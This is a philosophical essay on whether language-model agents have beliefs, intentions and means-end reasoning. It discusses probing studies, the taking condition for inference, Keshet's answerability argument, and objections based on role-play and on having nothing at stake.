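Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the model's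 record of a square, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The Othello model has something like beliefs about the board, but it learned to continue games rather than win them. Millière and Buckner see no evidence that it searches future moves for a winning line. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that beliefs normally work with desires, and leave open whether the representations in language models guide action stably enough to count as beliefs. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

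Millière and Buckner describe a test that researchers could adapt to the parcel robot. Suppose a language model sends the robot to the left-hand drawer when the key is in the right-hand one, and a probe finds that the model has the key's location recorded as the left-hand drawer. If the researchers correct only that record and the model then chooses the right-hand drawer, the mistake was probably something like a false belief. If the correction makes no difference, the mistake had some other cause.

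*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method for classifying internal states. Researchers list the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, then check which list a state matches. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams does this for intentions, using five features that philosophers associate with them, but he thinks a state can match to a greater or lesser degree.

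Williams considers two candidates, function vectors and output features. A function vector is a pattern of activations that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When Eric Todd and colleagues inserted the vector for opposites while a model was processing the word "common", the model produced "rare". An output feature is a representation that makes a model more likely to write something in particular, such as the representation of "rabbit" in Claude's couplet about the carrot.

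| Mark of an intention | Example in a person | Nearest thing in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| It directs behaviour | Someone who intends to put beer in the fridge does so | Both candidates cause the behaviour they represent |
| It can concern the distant future | Intending to retire at 65 | "Rabbit" is active before the line begins |
| It can be abstract | Intending to get a well-paid job | "Give the opposite" applies to many words |
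| It settles the matter | Intending to meet a friend for lunch rules out leaving town | "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence the line |
| It guides further planning | Someone who intends to go on holiday looks for tickets | The need for a rhyme activates suitable words, and "rabbit" shapes the words before it |

Iwan Williams describes the result as mixed in his paper's abstract, which is on his PhilPeople page. He considers commitment the weakest point. The model outputs probabilities for the next word, and software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might choose "rabbit" only seven times. The features therefore make an ending more likely but don't determine it.

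However, a language-model agent may be able to commit itself in another way. Once the software has picked a word, the word stays in the text and the model reads it at every later step. An agent that has written "I will fetch the key first" could treat the matter as settled, much as a forgetful person relies on a diary. The intention would then belong to the model and its text together. But agents don't always treat their written plans as settled. Qwen3-8B, for example, ignored its own note about where the phones belonged.

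### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

A state can have the right content and cause the right movement without any inference, as when Davidson's climber lets go only because his own thought unnerves him. The climber does not meet Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" (2014) for inference, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason.

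When an agent writes "The room is locked, so I need the key", the word "so" is weak evidence that it takes the first claim to support the second. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

The condition itself is also controversial. Carroll's regress shows that taking the premises to support the conclusion cannot just be another premise, so defenders have to say what else it is. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists object that the condition is too strict, because it excludes unconscious reasoning and most or all reasoning by animals.

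Critics of the condition define inference by how a system computes. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that apply the same procedure to any content. A model that writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may only have learned a link between those words, whereas the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works for any subject. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require sentence-like representations and a logical rule that preserves truth. The truth requirement does not suit means-end inference, because the decision to catch the 2.30 train is neither true nor false, so they would need to allow rules that preserve something like Kenny's satisfactoriness. Buckner's own minimum standard, designed to include animals, does not require logical rules or a language-like format. A crow that recognises a new hole as the kind of place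 where food gets lost would probably meet it.

Experiments give some support to the view that language models can meet these standards. One small network learned to trace variables through simple programs by a method that did not depend on the particular names or values. Models trained on ordinary text can also form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world sometimes overrides it. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner judge the case for reasoning in language models somewhat tenuous on the demanding views and increasingly suggestive on the computational ones.

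### Being answerable for the conclusion

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for their outputs, because those outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons". Someone who intends to keep a promise regards keeping it as their own act, and can recognise if they later fail. Keshet holds that this requires both mental states that mean something to the agent and the ability to regard actions as one's own, and that language models have neither. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

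Functionalists reply that a state's causal role makes it an intention, so a machine with the right organisation would have intentions. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good answer to someone who credits Block's lookup table with intelligence, but functionalists care about what happens between input and output, where a lookup table and a planner differ. Since Keshet allows that a physical system could have meaningful states, he still has to explain which kinds of organisation would give it such states, and why no language model has one.

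Keshet is right that picking a word at random is not a choice. But as he notes, the software can also be set to take the most probable word every time, which would remove the randomness and change nothing else in the process. Sampling therefore matters less to the argument than the paper's title suggests, and less than his claim that reasons do not guide the outputs. GPT-OSS-20B was far less likely to fetch the key once the door was gone, so it at least responded to a relevant fact. Keshet would say that the model did not recognise the fact as a reason, but this reply relies on the taking condition and faces the same objections.

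Answerability may also be required for moral responsibility rather than for means-end inference. A small child who drags a chair to a cupboard to reach the biscuits has found a means to an end, whether or not the child is to blame for taking them.

### Whose goal is it?

When a user asks an agent to deliver a parcel, the user supplies the agent's goal. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a reason to be cautious about saying that the agent itself wants anything. Millière and Buckner summarise Patrick Butlin's account, which separates agency from desire. On this account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, as many language-model agents arguably can. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents don't meet this standard because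 designers specify their goals.

A human courier also gets her goal from someone else. She may not care whether the parcel arrives, but she is clearly reasoning when she works out that she needs the key. One could object that she has made the goal her own, perhaps because she wants her wages, and that she could refuse the job. This difference is real, but it concerns why she has the goal rather than how she works out what it requires.

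The objection's criterion, having goals of one's own, is also met in cases that involve no reasoning. A man who absent-mindedly drives to his office on a Saturday has goals of his own, but he did not work out that driving there would serve any of them. Animals easily meet the criterion too, since a rat's hunger is its own even if an experimenter caused it. Having one's own goals therefore seems to be different from reasoning about means.

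In another version of the objection, the goal belongs to a character the model is playing. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have described chatbots as playing roles. Similarly, a novelist can work out how a burglar would get into Room 12 without wanting anything in it. The novelist's reasoning is theoretical because it settles what the burglar would do rather than what the novelist will do. But unlike the novelist's sentences, a language-model agent's sentences operate tools, so they can open a real door.

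A defender of the objection could reply that the novelist has a further goal, finishing the book, and would stop typing after learning that the sentences were opening doors. It is unclear whether a model has any goal of its own behind the role. If pleasing the user is such a goal, the model resembles the novelist. If the model has no such goal, one can conclude either that nobody has the burglar's goal or that the character is the agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion about separate sessions implies.

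### Only predicting what a reasoner would write

A model might write "so I'll fetch the key" only because a reasoner would probably write that next. Keshet similarly regards the reasoning steps that models write out as sequences of words produced from learned statistical patterns. Millière and Buckner call one form of this argument the "redescription fallacy". It concludes that a model only predicts text because developers trained it to predict text. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but it does not follow that animals only reproduce.

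Goldstein and Levinstein add that understanding physics is a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Working out a plan may likewise be a good way to predict what a planner will write. They cite a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. It first memorised answers, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised.

This reply shows that a predictor may contain reasoning, but not that the reasoning serves any goal of the predictor's. Given the log of a clumsy robot, a good predictor should add another clumsy step, whereas an agent trying to deliver the parcel should correct the mistake. Developers could test a model by giving it such a log and checking which it does.

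Whether the objection holds may depend on how the model was trained. As Williams points out, a model learning to guess the next word of an existing text is not generating anything, so its internal states may not have been selected for their effect on its behaviour. Developers later train the model on its own answers, rewarding those that people or other models rate highly, and this can select states for that effect. The objection could therefore be right about a model after the first stage of training but not after the second.

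People also sometimes act by predicting what a reasoner would do. A new courier may ask herself what an experienced colleague would do, and then do it. She is still reasoning from an end to a means, because she follows her colleague's example to get the parcel delivered. The objection better fits the man driving to his office on a Saturday, who does what usually comes next, and Adams's rats after long training. It would rule out means-end reasoning in people and animals only when they act from habit, which seems right, but its defenders still have to show that language models always act from habit.

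### Nothing at stake

A language model does not go hungry or lose its job if a delivery it planned fails. *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary* quotes an argument that most human goals have nothing to do with language and include basic physical desires, such as the desire for food. Keshet makes the related point that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Similarly, a model that chose a useless means would have failed its user without having reasoned badly.

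One reply appeals to functions. As Millière and Buckner explain, many philosophers think that a state can be mistaken if it has the function of representing something, and that a history of selection, including training, can give it that function. A model's record of where the key is could then be wrong regardless of how anyone interprets it. This explains how a model could make mistakes, but not how anything could matter to it, since a heart also has a function and nothing matters to a heart.

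It is less clear that something must matter to a reasoner. A solicitor carrying out a stranger's will on her last day before retirement may gain nothing by getting it right, but she can still reason well about how to find the heirs. A defender of the objection could reply that she cares about doing her job properly, while a model does not care about anything. Having something at stake is also not enough to make behavior reasoning. The man who drives to the wrong place out of habit has a great deal at stake if he is late for an operation, but he is still acting from habit. Animals easily meet the requirement, since outcome devaluation works only because the food matters to the rat.

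The objection is most plausible as a claim about goals. If having a goal involves caring whether one achieves it, a model that works out how to deliver a parcel does not have the goal of delivering it, and neither does the building manager who works out how a parcel could get into Room 12 at night. Unlike the manager, the model then sends for the key. An interpretationist can say that having the goal consists in acting this way across enough different circumstances. A defender of the objection can answer that a thermostat also acts to bring about a result, though nobody thinks it cares about the temperature.
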